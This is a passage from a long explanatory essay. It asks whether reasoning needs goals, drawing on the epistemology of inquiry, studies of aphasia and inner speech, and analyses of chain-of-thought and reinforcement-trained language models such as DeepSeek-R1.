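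If ideal reasoners count, the two theories refute the claim that anything that reasons must have preferences about the world. They don't refute the claim that a reasoner short of time needs some guide to what is worth thinking about. That guide may not need to be a utility function. Garrabrant and colleagues speculate that a program trying to settle Goldbach's conjecture could use a logical inductor to estimate which other mathematical facts are likely to be related. The program would already have its question, and the inductor's estimates of relevance would just be more credences.

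### Counting windows

Philosophers have reached the same problem from a different starting point. Friedman imagines standing outside Grand Central Station in New York for an hour to count the windows of the Chrysler Building. She could learn about the people, signs and conversations around her, and she could work out endless things from what she already knows. If she does much of either, she will lose count, so she ought to ignore most of her evidence.

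She bases this on the principle that if you want to figure something out, you ought to do what that requires. But philosophers who study knowledge usually hold that you are always permitted to believe what you have excellent evidence for. So for most of the hour, she is both permitted and not permitted to form beliefs about the passers-by. Some philosophers go further and say that you *ought* to believe whatever your evidence supports, in which case she can't satisfy both requirements.

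Friedman would resolve the conflict by giving up the blanket permission to believe what the evidence supports. This has odd results. Suppose you are working out your share of a restaurant bill when you overhear that someone at the next table had twenty-eight guests for Thanksgiving. You now know this on good evidence. On her view, coming to know it may still have been a mistake in how you handled knowledge, not just bad manners or a waste of time.

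If she is right, the norms of good reasoning depend partly on what you are trying to find out, which would support the first position. But this dependence comes from our limits, as she recognises when she allows that a creature with much greater powers might count the windows and take in everything else too. Solomonoff's predictor also lacks these limits, so it would not lose count while attending to other things.

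Falbo (2023) replies in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?* ("zetetic" means "related to inquiry") that norms of inquiry are ordinary practical norms. Someone who wants to cook a gourmet dinner has a reason to go to the shops, but this doesn't create a special domain of gastronomic norms. Going to the shops is just a means to an end, and so is counting windows carefully. Falbo also uses an example from the philosopher Sophie Horowitz. People think better when they aren't hungry, so if every useful step in an inquiry fell under the norms of knowledge, those norms would sometimes require eating a sandwich.

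The philosopher Christoph Kelp answers the shopping example by arguing that inquiry, unlike shopping, has a built-in aim. People go to the shops for many reasons, but a detective who peers at the wall through a magnifying glass without trying to find anything out isn't inquiring. Kelp thinks this aim gives inquiry its own norms. Falbo responds that chess, archery and snooker have built-in aims too, so each would need a separate domain of norms. *On instrumental zetetic normativity* agrees with Falbo that our duties to inquire are practical. Haziza, in *Reconciling the Epistemic and the Zetetic*, thinks that epistemic norms and norms of inquiry can be made to fit together without giving up the ones Friedman rejects.

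Falbo's view is more convincing as an account of belief. When someone counting windows gets distracted by a smudge of pink goop and correctly concludes that it's old gum, something has gone wrong, but the belief about the gum is fine. This fits the second position. But Friedman and Falbo both treat inquiry as something people do in pursuit of an aim, and neither describes an inquirer with no interest in the answer.

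### When goals reach the predictions

If goals should direct attention, it matters whether they also influence conclusions. In 2026 a writer on an online forum claimed that they often do. According to the writer, people imagining possible futures tend to skip the ones they can't bear. The easiest way to do this is to treat those futures as unlikely, which makes people's predictions worse and leaves them unprepared when things go wrong. The writer recommends imagining futures evenly, including the awful ones, and using preferences only to choose what to do now. The claim rests on informal observation of the writer and acquaintances, and the writer describes it as mostly observed rather than rigorously justified.

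The claim is plausible, but it isn't an objection to the value of computation. Someone who calculated the value of checking the ice on the pond would think hardest about the future in which she falls through, which a frightened person avoids thinking about. Her preferences would affect what she checked, but they wouldn't change her credence of 0.99 before she checked it. The danger comes when she uses her preferences to select evidence. If she reads only the reports that say the ice is thick, she can update correctly on each one and still end up far too confident, unless she allows for how she chose them.

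A reasoner also can't always finish predicting before it starts choosing. A participant in another forum discussion gives the example of a programmer who could write an ambitious or a modest version of a program. The ambitious version would require redesigning the program's foundations this week, while the modest one would need only small improvements. To decide what to work on first, she needs to predict which version she will end up writing. But that depends on what she learns this week, which depends on what she decides to work on. She can't make a neutral forecast first and then consult her goals, because the forecast has to include a decision she hasn't made yet.

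## What does language do in human thought: carry information or direct action?

Many people feel that they reason in words. Around 1990 the psychologist Russell Hurlburt gave volunteers headphones that bleeped at random moments, and asked them to note what was going through their minds at each bleep. Most reported inner speech at more than half of the bleeps, although the samples were small and the figure ranged from 7 to 80 percent.

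Language may only communicate thoughts that form without it, in which case inner speech is a kind of commentary. It may instead be a medium in which people hold and combine some of their thoughts. Or it may be a tool people use to keep their own attention on a task or remind themselves what comes next. Someone near the icy bridge could tell a friend that it's closed, could work out that it's closed by combining two sentences, or could mutter "go upstream" to stop herself taking her usual route.

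These explanations give goals different roles. In an account of language as communication, speakers have aims, as theories of meaning like Grice's stress, but the thoughts they express need not involve any. An account of language as the medium of thought needs no goals, because sentences can combine by rule. Using language to direct oneself does require goals, because telling oneself to "go upstream" helps only someone who is trying to cross the river.

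### Quiet language areas

*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) makes the fullest case for the claim in its title. Much of the evidence comes from functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in the blood. Experimenters first find each volunteer's language areas by comparing brain activity during sentence reading with activity during a similar-looking task without language. These areas, mostly on the left side of the brain, respond to speech, writing and sign language, and are also active when the volunteer produces language. They respond more to sentences than to lists of words, and more to words than to made-up ones like "blunker", so they seem to handle both grammar and word meaning.

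The volunteer then does another task in the scanner while the experimenters measure activity in the same areas. They locate the areas in each person because nearby areas do other kinds of thinking, and averaging over many brains can blur the two together. Fedorenko and colleagues report that the language areas are largely inactive while people do arithmetic, solve logic problems, read computer code or think about what someone else believes.

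Language areas do sometimes respond during nonverbal tasks. In a 2021 study that Fedorenko and colleagues cite, Anna Ivanova and others asked people to judge pictures of events. The pictures activated their language areas, though less than sentences about the same events did. But people with severe language loss judged the pictures as well as anyone else. A language area can evidently be active during a task that doesn't need it, so studies of brain damage are better evidence than brain activity about what thinking requires.

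Arithmetic, logic and computer code draw on different brain areas from language, known as the "multiple demand" network. Fedorenko and colleagues describe this network as supporting goal-directed behaviour, including solving unfamiliar problems. So separating reasoning from language doesn't separate it from goals, since logic and goal-directed problem solving draw on the same network. This overlap doesn't prove that logic needs goals, because one network can do several jobs, and anyone who solves a logic problem in a scanner is also trying to do what the experimenter asked.

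### Three men who could still calculate

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage. In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) tested three men in their fifties with severe aphasia. S.O. and P.R. had suffered strokes, and S.A. had suffered a brain infection that also damaged blood vessels. S.O. had been a university professor with advanced mathematical skills.

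The men could still match most single words to pictures, but they could hardly name anything aloud and had lost most of their grammar. In one test, they heard or read a sentence such as "The man killed the lion" and chose between a picture of a man killing a lion and a picture of a lion killing a man. None of them did better than chance.

| Test | Score from guessing | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
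| Matching spoken words to pictures (out of 66) | 16.5 | 60 | 61 | 60 |
| Naming pictures aloud (out of 60) | – | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Matching spoken sentences to pictures (out of 100) | 50 | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Matching written sentences to pictures (out of 100) | 50 | 42 | 43 | 49 |
| Judging whether written sentences are grammatical (out of 40) | 20 | 26 | 35 | 21 |

Varley and colleagues then gave the men arithmetic problems with the same kinds of structure. In subtraction, the order of the numbers decides whether 60 and 90 give 30 or −30, just as the order of the nouns in a sentence decides who killed whom. Some problems had brackets, as in 12 ÷ (3 × 2), where working from left to right gives 8 instead of 2. In another task the men had to write a number bigger than 1 and smaller than 2, then a bigger one that was still smaller than 2, and so on until they had ten. All three men could still carry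 out the basic procedures of calculation and solve problems with brackets.

This is strong evidence that an adult can follow the structure of a sum without being able to follow the structure of a sentence. It is weaker evidence about the role of words, since the men still understood many of them, and S.O. could usually recognise an ungrammatical sentence. P.R. even relied on words to say how many counters were on the table. He counted up from one and stopped at the right number, and he couldn't name zero, which isn't in that series.

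Other abilities besides calculation can survive aphasia. According to The New York Times (2024), people with aphasia can still play chess, which requires planning, and can see that if 123 goes with 321, then 456 goes with 654. One man whom Varley studied had little language left beyond nouns, yet he drove and managed his family's money. In 1980 André Roch Lecours and Yves Joanette described a monk, "Brother John", who lost his language for hours at a time during epileptic seizures. During one such spell he still showed goal-directed planning in the ordinary sense. He got off a train at the right stop with his luggage, found a hotel in a town he didn't know, and got a meal by pointing at the menu.

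People can also reason about what others think without much grammar. *Intact first- and second-order false belief reasoning*, by Ian Apperly and colleagues (2006), describes a patient, PH, who had trouble even with clauses like "she thinks that …". Some psychologists believe children need such clauses to learn that beliefs can be false. Yet PH made almost no mistakes when working out what someone with a false belief would think or do.

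Kean et al. (2026) combined the two methods to study deductive and inductive logic, scanning healthy adults and testing two people with severe aphasia. PsyPost's *Neuroscientists reveal that logical reasoning does not require language* reports that these two people and 40 control adults did non-verbal versions of the reasoning tasks, such as completing a pattern of shapes. Kean et al. conclude that distinct neural systems support language and logical reasoning. MIT's *Separating logic and language* points out that logic demands precision that language often lacks, and that language moves one word at a time, while working out a conclusion may not.

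### Evidence on the other side

Not everyone with aphasia reasons well. *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language* describes the view of the neurologist Henry Head, who thought aphasia impaired the purposeful use of symbols of any kind, not only words. He held that patients could do tasks that needed only simple perception but failed when they needed a symbol as an intermediate step.

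A more recent paper, *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment*, also finds that impaired language and impaired reasoning often go together. Patients with the most severe language problems did especially badly on a card-sorting test in which they had to work out the new rule each time it changed without warning. The paper also describes Chelsea, a woman deaf from birth who was not exposed to language until she was 32. She did well on several visual tasks but badly on reasoning tests.

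Fedorenko and colleagues expect results like these in groups of patients, because the language areas lie close to areas for reasoning and a large stroke can damage both. Even one patient who loses language but still reasons shows that reasoning can continue without it, however many others lose both. This reply accounts for the stroke patients but not for Chelsea, who had no brain injury. Her case suggests that growing up without language harms reasoning, but children also learn much of what they know through language, so people like her miss much more than grammar and vocabulary. Fedorenko and colleagues note that deaf children who go for years with little language can still learn mathematics and build up chains of cause and effect, although some kinds of reasoning come late.

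The three men in *Agrammatic but numerate* had learned arithmetic while they still had language, so language may help build an ability that later works without it. Fedorenko and colleagues doubt this for most kinds of reasoning, partly because scans show separate systems even in young children, but they call the evidence on development complex and controversial.

Another objection is that language was never mainly for communicating, a view Noam Chomsky has long held. Watumull's *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, a reply to Fedorenko and colleagues, goes further and argues that language isn't *for* anything, any more than art is. On this account, language creates thoughts rather than expressing them, and people use it primarily to communicate with themselves. The argument draws on aesthetics and Chomsky's theory of grammar. It's compatible with language making *some* thoughts possible,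 but the evidence from the patients makes it hard to believe that those thoughts include arithmetic or logic.

### The corner by the blue wall

The philosopher Peter Carruthers accepts that much thinking survives aphasia. In 2002 he proposed that language has the narrower job of combining the outputs of separate mental systems. Suppose a toy is in the corner of a room. A system that deals with shapes might produce the thought that the toy is in a corner with a long wall on the left and a short wall on the right. A system that deals with objects and colours might produce the thought that it's near a blue wall. According to Carruthers, neither system can form the combined thought, but grammar can, because a sentence about the corner's shape has room for another adjective. "A short wall" can become "a short blue wall", and in his view this can happen without the sentence being conscious.

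Carruthers thinks that animals also have a simple practical system, which takes the strongest desire and looks for a belief about how to satisfy it. On his theory, this goal-directed planning came first and doesn't need language. He thinks people do need language for at least one kind of inference, which is combining facts when they aren't yet deciding what to do.

His best evidence came from experiments on disoriented people. A person watches someone hide a toy in a corner of a rectangular room with one short blue wall and three white ones, then closes their eyes and turns around until they no longer know which way they are facing. The shape of the room narrows the search to two corners, because opposite corners of a rectangle look alike, and the blue wall distinguishes between them. In 1986 Ken Cheng found that disoriented rats searched the two matching corners equally often, even when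 other cues were available. In the 1990s Linda Hermer and Elizabeth Spelke found the same in young children. Adults go straight to the correct corner, and among children the only good predictor of success was whether they spontaneously used phrases like "left of the red one".

In 1999 Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Alla Katsnelson tried to stop adults from using language by having them repeat a stream of speech as they heard it while searching a small room. Like rats and toddlers, these adults confused the two matching corners. Other adults who copied a rhythm with their hands, which was meant to be at least as demanding, still found the right corner. In further tests, adults who were repeating speech could remember the colour or the shape by itself. They had trouble only when they needed both together, as the theory predicted.

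The result didn't hold up well in other conditions. Amy Learmonth and colleagues found that many young children succeed in a larger room. Chickens and monkeys can use shape and landmarks too. In 2008 Kristin Ratliff and Nora Newcombe repeated the experiment with adults. Repeating speech interfered when people got no clear instructions, but not when they were told explicitly what the task would be. A nonverbal spatial task interfered at least as much. In a larger room neither task stopped people from using the coloured wall.

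In response to the earlier findings, Carruthers argued that a larger room gives a child more time and more reason to think before walking to a corner. He also argued that a chicken might use the two facts one after the other without ever combining them, first finding the blue wall and then picking the end with the right shape. Chickens may do this, but then human adults could too, and finding the right corner would no longer be evidence that anyone had formed the combined thought.

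People with aphasia provide a more direct test. In *Language, cognition, and the nature of modularity*, Varley and Siegal (2003) replied to Carruthers that these patients show considerable ability to combine information from different domains without language. Fedorenko and colleagues note that people with severe aphasia can also find their way around. Language may make it easier to combine facts, but the stronger claim that people can't do so without it looks wrong.

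The case for language as a format for storing facts is better. In 2001 Spelke and Sanna Tsivkin taught new sums and number facts to students who spoke both Russian and English. The students recalled facts involving exact numbers better in the language they had learned them in, but the language made no difference for approximate numbers. So people seem to keep some exact facts in words. Words aren't the only format available, though, since S.A. struggled with spoken number words but was perfect with written digits.

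Thought that doesn't use English or Russian could still be structured like sentences. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that people think in an inner *language of thought*, a system of symbols with its own grammar. If Fodor is right, even someone who can't understand a spoken or written sentence can reason by moving from one inner sentence to another. Adams (2020), in *Global aphasia and the language of thought*, argues that severe aphasia supports Fodor's view, because something must be carrying the patients' thoughts. But the patients' success shows only that they have *some* way of representing problems, and Fedorenko and colleagues list whether thought relies on symbols as an open question.

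### Talking oneself through a task

In *Thought and Language* (1934), the psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued that people first use language to direct others and then turn it on themselves. Young children often talk aloud while they play, to nobody in particular. Jean Piaget had taken this as a sign that they couldn't yet adopt a listener's point of view, and expected it to die out as they became more sociable. Vygotsky tested this by putting obstacles in children's way. For example, a child about to draw might find the paper or the right pencil missing. When this happened, the children's self-directed talk almost doubled.

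Vygotsky described a boy of five who was drawing a tram when his pencil broke. The boy pressed harder, got only a colourless groove, and muttered "It's broken". Then he picked up some paints and drew a tram that had broken in an accident. His remark had changed his plan. Vygotsky also noticed that younger children name a drawing after they finish it, and older ones name it before they start. He concluded that children's talk to themselves goes silent rather than dying out, and becomes the inner speech of adults.

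Later researchers confirmed that children talk to themselves more when a task is hard. Children who talk to themselves more also tend to do better on puzzles that require planning a short series of moves, such as the Tower of London. That doesn't show that the talking helps, because children who are good at planning might also have more to say about it.

An experiment by Michael Emerson and Akira Miyake (2003) comes closer to showing that inner speech plays a causal role. Adults worked through lists of simple arithmetic problems, either doing the same operation throughout or alternating between addition and subtraction. Alternating takes longer, and the extra time is called the *switch cost*. When people had to say "a-b-c" over and over as they worked, which blocked inner speech, the switch cost rose sharply, but tapping a foot instead had no such effect.

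People needed their inner speech most when nothing on the page told them whether to add or subtract, and much less when each problem had a plus or minus sign. Making the sums harder didn't make them need it more. So inner speech seems to have helped people remember which operation came next rather than do the arithmetic.

When someone working through a list of arithmetic problems silently says "subtract" to herself, the distinction between carrying information and directing action is unclear. The word serves the same function as a printed minus sign, and neither supplies a goal. It directs her only because she has already agreed to work through the list. A full explanation of her behaviour therefore has to include a goal, but it needn't include a utility function. Like the Logic Theorist, she has to know what counts as the next step, and she can know that without ranking outcomes.

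In 2023 Johanne Nedergaard, Mikkel Wallentin and Gary Lupyan reviewed 101 studies that used this kind of interference. They found that inner language probably helps people remember and sort things that are easy to name, remind themselves what they are supposed to be doing, and hold intermediate results in mental arithmetic. There was less evidence that it helps people combine information from different senses, think about detailed images that are hard to name, or work out what others believe. The results fit self-direction fairly well and Carruthers's proposal rather badly. They also fit the evidence from aphasia, because losing an aid can slow someone down without making the task impossible.

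Ratliff and Newcombe's experiment shows a weakness of the method, which is that repeating speech takes up attention as well as language. If it impairs someone's thinking, researchers can't tell whether the cause is lost language or lost attention unless an equally difficult wordless task does less damage. Blocking inner speech for a minute also leaves a person's vocabulary and grammar intact, so even if their thinking isn't disrupted, vocabulary and grammar may still contribute to it.

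### What language models suggest about words

In *Language and Thought*, the philosopher Rothschild (2024) treats the development of AI as a huge experiment in cognitive science, one that could show what language does for a mind. He says that neural networks without language have done very well at narrow tasks such as recognising faces or playing Go, but that only systems that learn from large amounts of text reason fairly well across many subjects, such as physics, numbers and other people's motives. Since computing power and data went into many kinds of system, he thinks language made the difference.

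His explanation is that language is compact. The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits to store. Fifteen seconds of poor-quality video of the theft takes about 12 million, most of which encode details like the thief's jacket and the colour of the wall. A system predicting what happens next in the video must deal with those details or first learn to ignore them, whereas the person who wrote the sentence has already left them out.

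This also affects the case for communication. Fedorenko and colleagues point to many ways in which languages are efficient. For instance, languages tend to keep linked words close together. In "Alfred said that Zoe gave pizza to monkeys who wanted bananas", seven pairs of linked words are neighbours and three pairs have one word between them, for a total distance of 7 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 13. A word order that few languages use, with verbs after their objects but prepositions before their nouns, would raise the total to 22. Shorter distances make a sentence easier to say and understand.

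Rothschild replies that brevity could be just as useful for thinking, so either thinking or communication might explain why language is efficient. This is a fair reply to the general point about efficiency, but it doesn't address ambiguity, which Fedorenko and colleagues say communication explains better. A listener can usually tell from context which sense of a word the speaker means, so reusing short words saves effort. Our thoughts don't seem to be ambiguous in that way, and ambiguity would be of little use in a medium for thinking.

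Rothschild is cautious about applying findings from language models to people, because the models learn from vastly more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and lack the abilities that infants and animals have without words. The models also learn facts about the world along with the language, so their success may owe as much to the facts as to the language. He accepts that language may not be necessary for any form of thought that researchers have tested, but he claims that it makes some inferences much easier.

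The argument has a gap, because machines have no comparable nonverbal record of human thinking to learn from. Text contains people's explanations, proofs and arguments, whereas a street camera records only what happened in front of it. Training on text might therefore succeed because text contains human reasoning, and not only because it is in language.

Language is compact because it encodes, as Rothschild says, the facts "that we care about". We have the short word "stolen", for example, because people want to keep their belongings. A machine that learns from our sentences therefore gets a rough guide to what is worth noticing, which a reasoner with limited time needs. The machine can use this guide without caring about theft itself, although the guide exists only because people cared.

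### Goals before words

In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026), a cognitive scientist at MIT, says he thinks intelligence starts before language, with the capacity to model a changing world and choose actions that will probably achieve one's goals. Mice do this with tiny brains and no language. In his account, a mind favours the actions with the highest expected utility, counted as rewards minus costs, and he says this describes, "in a deep sense", how all animals' brains work. Language then extends an already rational mind by letting people learn from others and imagine situations they have never met.

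He supports this partly by pointing to the uneven performance of language models. In December 2025, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on a demanding contest for high school students but less than 75 percent on one for third and fourth graders. Such evidence goes out of date quickly, and a model could make mistakes in a children's contest for many reasons other than lacking goals.

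Tenenbaum and his colleagues have built programs that offer more interesting support. In one experiment, people read descriptions of tables with stacks of red and yellow blocks, and judged whether more red or yellow blocks would fall off if someone bumped the table. A language model only translated each description into code, and a physics simulation did the reasoning by running the code several times with small variations. The average results predicted people's answers almost as well as an earlier model that worked from pictures.

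A second program answers questions about sports by writing a small model for each occasion. Suppose Sam and Kay win a canoe race, and the question is whether Sam is strong. To see how the reasoning goes, give Sam an even chance of being strong beforehand, and say that the pair would win 80 percent of the time if he is and 40 percent if he isn't. After the win, the probability that he is strong is

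$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.4}=\frac{2}{3}$$

Now someone mentions that Kay could barely stay awake. The program must add a variable for tiredness, which changes the chances of winning. If the pair would win 60 percent of the time with Kay tired and Sam strong, but only 10 percent with Kay tired and Sam weak, the probability that Sam is strong rises to 6/7. People adjust their judgments in much the same way, and the program matched those judgments better than a language model alone did.

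These programs are good evidence that words and reasoning can be separate parts of one system. They don't support the claim that reasoning starts from goals, because neither the block simulation nor the sports program needs goals of its own to answer a question. Each takes a question from the experimenters and computes a probability, which is what the second position says inference is. Tenenbaum's larger theory gives utilities a central place, but the evidence for that part is animal behaviour. A mouse that finds a new way round an obstacle is probably planning toward a goal, but it could behave as if it were maximising a utility function without its brain containing an explicit one.

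The patients' cases also can't settle whether goals come first, because the patients kept both their reasoning and their aims when they lost language. Brother John wanted a bed and a meal. S.A., S.O. and P.R. sat through long lists of sums, presumably because they wanted to get them right or to oblige the people who had set them. To test whether humans can reason without goals, researchers would need someone who had lost every goal but could still reason, and that person would also need some reason to take the test.

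## Can step-by-step reasoning in words be explained by prediction alone?

Language models often answer a hard question better after writing out intermediate steps. This is puzzling for a system that only estimates what comes next, because the steps add no evidence beyond the question and what the model had already learned. Probabilities alone can explain the improvement, which is simpler than supposing that the model writes the steps for a purpose, as people do when they talk themselves through a problem.

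### Frost, ice and a closed bridge

Suppose a model has read weather reports that mention frost and icy bridges, and traffic notices that mention icy bridges and closures. It has never read anything that mentions both frost and a closure. Call frost A, an icy bridge B and a closed bridge C, and suppose that frost affects closures only by making the bridge icy. The texts support these probabilities:

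$$P(B\mid A)=0.9,\quad P(C\mid B)=0.8,\quad P(C\mid \text{not }B)=0.1,\quad P(B)=0.5$$

Someone now asks how likely a closure is after a frost. To answer at once, the model needs a direct link between frost and closures, and it never learned one. The best it can do is fall back on how often the bridge is closed in general:

$$P(C)=0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.1=0.45$$

If it first considers whether the bridge is icy, it can use the links it did learn:

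$$P(C\mid A)=0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.1=0.73$$

The right answer is 0.73. The model had all the necessary information in separate pieces, and the middle step combined them. The calculation doesn't rank any state of the bridge above another.

Prystawski, Li and Goodman proposed this explanation in *Why think step by step?* (2023). Their example is the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" Wikipedia's page on France names the capital and its page on Paris describes the climate, but the France page typically doesn't describe Paris's climate. They call such data *local*, because things that strongly affect each other appear together and more distantly related things don't.

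They also prove a theorem about a chain of variables in which a learner only ever sees neighbours, two at a time. The learner picks its estimates $q$ to minimise

$$R(q)=H(p,q)+H(u,q)$$

Here $H$ is the average logarithmic penalty, $p$ is the distribution of the training data, and $u$ treats every possible sequence as equally likely. The first term pulls the estimates toward the data and the second toward even odds. Only the second term applies to two variables that never appear together, so the direct estimate is even odds. By the theorem, chaining through the variables in between gives a less biased estimate than the direct one.

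In the bridge example, suppose the pull toward even odds has a weight of one fifth. The learner's three conditional probabilities become 0.82, 0.74 and 0.18, and chaining them gives 0.82 × 0.74 + 0.18 × 0.18, or about 0.64. That is 0.09 below the truth, while the direct estimate of 0.5 is 0.23 below it. When Prystawski and colleagues trained real networks, the direct estimates tended toward the overall frequency (0.45 in the example) rather than even odds. They say their theorem doesn't explain this, though chaining helps in both cases.

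### A model that picks its own steps

Prystawski and colleagues built ten artificial worlds, each with 100 variables that could be 0 or 1 and 100 random links through which some variables influenced others. For each world they generated a million short texts. Each text listed the values of a cluster of nearby variables, in lines like "X42=1", but left out about a fifth of them at random. The researchers also chose 25 pairs of variables that had a strong statistical connection but no direct link, and never let both members of a pair appear in the same text.

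They trained a small language model from scratch on each world's texts, then had it estimate the probability of one variable given another. The model either answered at once or first wrote down values for other variables, and in the second case they averaged its estimates over ten runs. Writing first made the estimates significantly more accurate, but only when variables that appeared together in the texts also influenced each other. It made little difference when each text covered nearly every variable. When variables were grouped by another world's pattern of influences, the model didn't learn reliable links that it could chain. Having it write values for irrelevant variables didn't help either.

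Local data also reduced the amount of training needed. With local texts and written steps, the model closely matched the true probabilities after about 120 million tokens. A model trained on nearly complete texts, including pairs that never appeared together in the other models' training data, needed more than three times as much training to do as well when it answered directly.

The most important result here is that the model picked its own steps, although the experimenters chose the question. Each text began with the name of its target variable, and the model kept writing variables until it reached the target. About 70 percent of the time, the variables it wrote were enough to carry all the influence between the two variables in question. With clusters from the wrong world, this happened only 34 percent of the time. Nobody rewarded the model for useful steps. It wrote relevant variables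 because its training texts put related variables near each other. A habit like this lets a reasoner be selective without weighing its options.

These worlds are much simpler than ordinary language, with no grammar and no abstract ideas. Real training text also contains millions of worked solutions, so a base model might write out steps partly because people do. Such imitation doesn't require goals either, but it doesn't explain why the steps help.

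### Averaging over what might be written

Statisticians have a general way to describe an unobserved step, which is to treat it as a hidden variable. Let $x$ be a question, $z$ the written reasoning and $y$ the answer. The probability of the answer is then a sum over every possible piece of reasoning:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)$$

The bridge calculation was a sum of this kind with only two possible pieces of reasoning, "it's icy" and "it isn't". In general there are far too many to add up, so the model samples, and a single sample can mislead. Nine times in ten the model writes "it's icy" and then gives a 0.8 chance of a closure. Otherwise it writes "it isn't" and gives a 0.1 chance. The right answer is 0.73, which is the average over many runs. People who run a chat model several times and take the most common answer are doing something similar.

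According to *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023), treating reasoning as a hidden variable is useful when it is hard to model the answer directly from the question, but easier to model the reasoning from the question and the answer from the reasoning. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) derives a way to train a model on questions and answers alone, without examples of reasoning. For each question, the procedure works out which reasoning probably led to the known answer and makes the model more likely to produce it.

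This may look like teaching a model to argue for a conclusion it has already seen. Suppose the training data records a frosty morning when the bridge was closed. Given the closure, the probability that the bridge was icy is 0.72/0.73, or about 0.99. On frosty mornings when the bridge stayed open, it is 0.18/0.27, or about 0.67. If closures make up 73 percent of the frosty mornings in the data, the average is

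$$0.73\times\frac{0.72}{0.73}+0.27\times\frac{0.18}{0.27}=0.9$$

So the model still writes "it's icy" nine times in ten, as it should. Hindsight doesn't bias it as long as the answers in the training data occur in their true proportions.

A predictor writes each step as often as the evidence supports it, whatever conclusion follows. A system that chose its words for their effects would behave differently. If its goal were to conclude that the bridge was closed, it would write "it's icy" every time and put the chance of a closure at 0.8. If its goal were the opposite conclusion, it would write "it isn't" every time and put the chance at only 0.1.

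A reward for correct answers changes this. If a model draws its final word from its probabilities, it answers "closed" on 73 percent of frosty mornings and is right 0.73² + 0.27² = 61 percent of the time. If it always answers "closed", it is right 73 percent of the time, so training that rewards right answers pushes it toward always saying "closed". That answer is still based on a sound estimate, but it is now a best guess, strengthened in training because of how such guesses scored. The logarithmic penalty, by contrast, is lowest when the model gives "closed" a probability of 0.73.

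### How DeepSeek rewarded its model

The best-documented case of this kind of training is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model (DeepSeek-AI, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. A program checked the answer against the known solution or by running the model's code on test cases. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

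For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts. If attempt $i$ earned reward $r_i$, the training procedure computed

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

and made the attempt more likely if $A_i$ was positive and less likely if it was negative. Suppose, leaving out the reward for format, that 4 of the 16 were correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. A small penalty also kept the model from drifting too far from a recent version of itself.

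Over 10,400 rounds of this, the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students, rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent. Taking the most common of many answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7 percent. The model's written reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. It also suddenly started to use the word "wait" much more often. In one solution it stopped partway, wrote that this was an "aha moment", and started the problem again.

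The reasoning also sometimes mixed English and Chinese, which makes sense if the words served to reach an answer and not to inform a reader. For the later model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward for keeping to one language, which made performance slightly worse in its tests.

DeepSeek-AI describes all this as the model developing its own strategies for solving problems. But a base model's training data already contains a great deal of mathematics, including examples of people saying "wait" and correcting themselves. The reward might have taught the model new ways to reason, or it might only have made the model use its existing ones more often.

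### Two hundred and fifty-six attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving base models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is right. A model with a 2 percent chance of solving a problem on a single attempt has about a 99 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (1 − 0.98²⁵⁶).

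The researchers compared base models with reward-trained versions of the same models, including Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, on six sets of mathematics problems. They ran similar tests on code and on problems with pictures. The reward-trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one set, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems with 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt score from 26.1 to 42.5 percent but lowered the share of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts.

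Some of the base model's correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. They checked 25 very hard problems that the base model solved in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 24 had at least one correct attempt with sound reasoning. They also found that the base model gave high probability to the solutions the reward-trained model wrote, although this check covered only two problems. They conclude that the training made good solutions more frequent without adding new ones.

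Some 2026 results support this view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The model solved all 29 without reinforcement learning when given up to 64 attempts at each.

But when a base model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, the experimenters, not the model, identify the correct solution, using an answer key. Without an answer key, someone who needed to know whether a bridge was safe would have 256 answers and no way to tell which to trust. So the finding leaves open the first position's question of what selects the good steps from all the possible ones.

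### Selecting by probability

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) offer an answer that uses neither rewards nor an answer key. They sample whole texts in proportion to $p^\alpha$, where $p$ is the probability a base model gives the text and $\alpha$ is set to 4. A text twice as probable as another is then 16 times as likely to appear.

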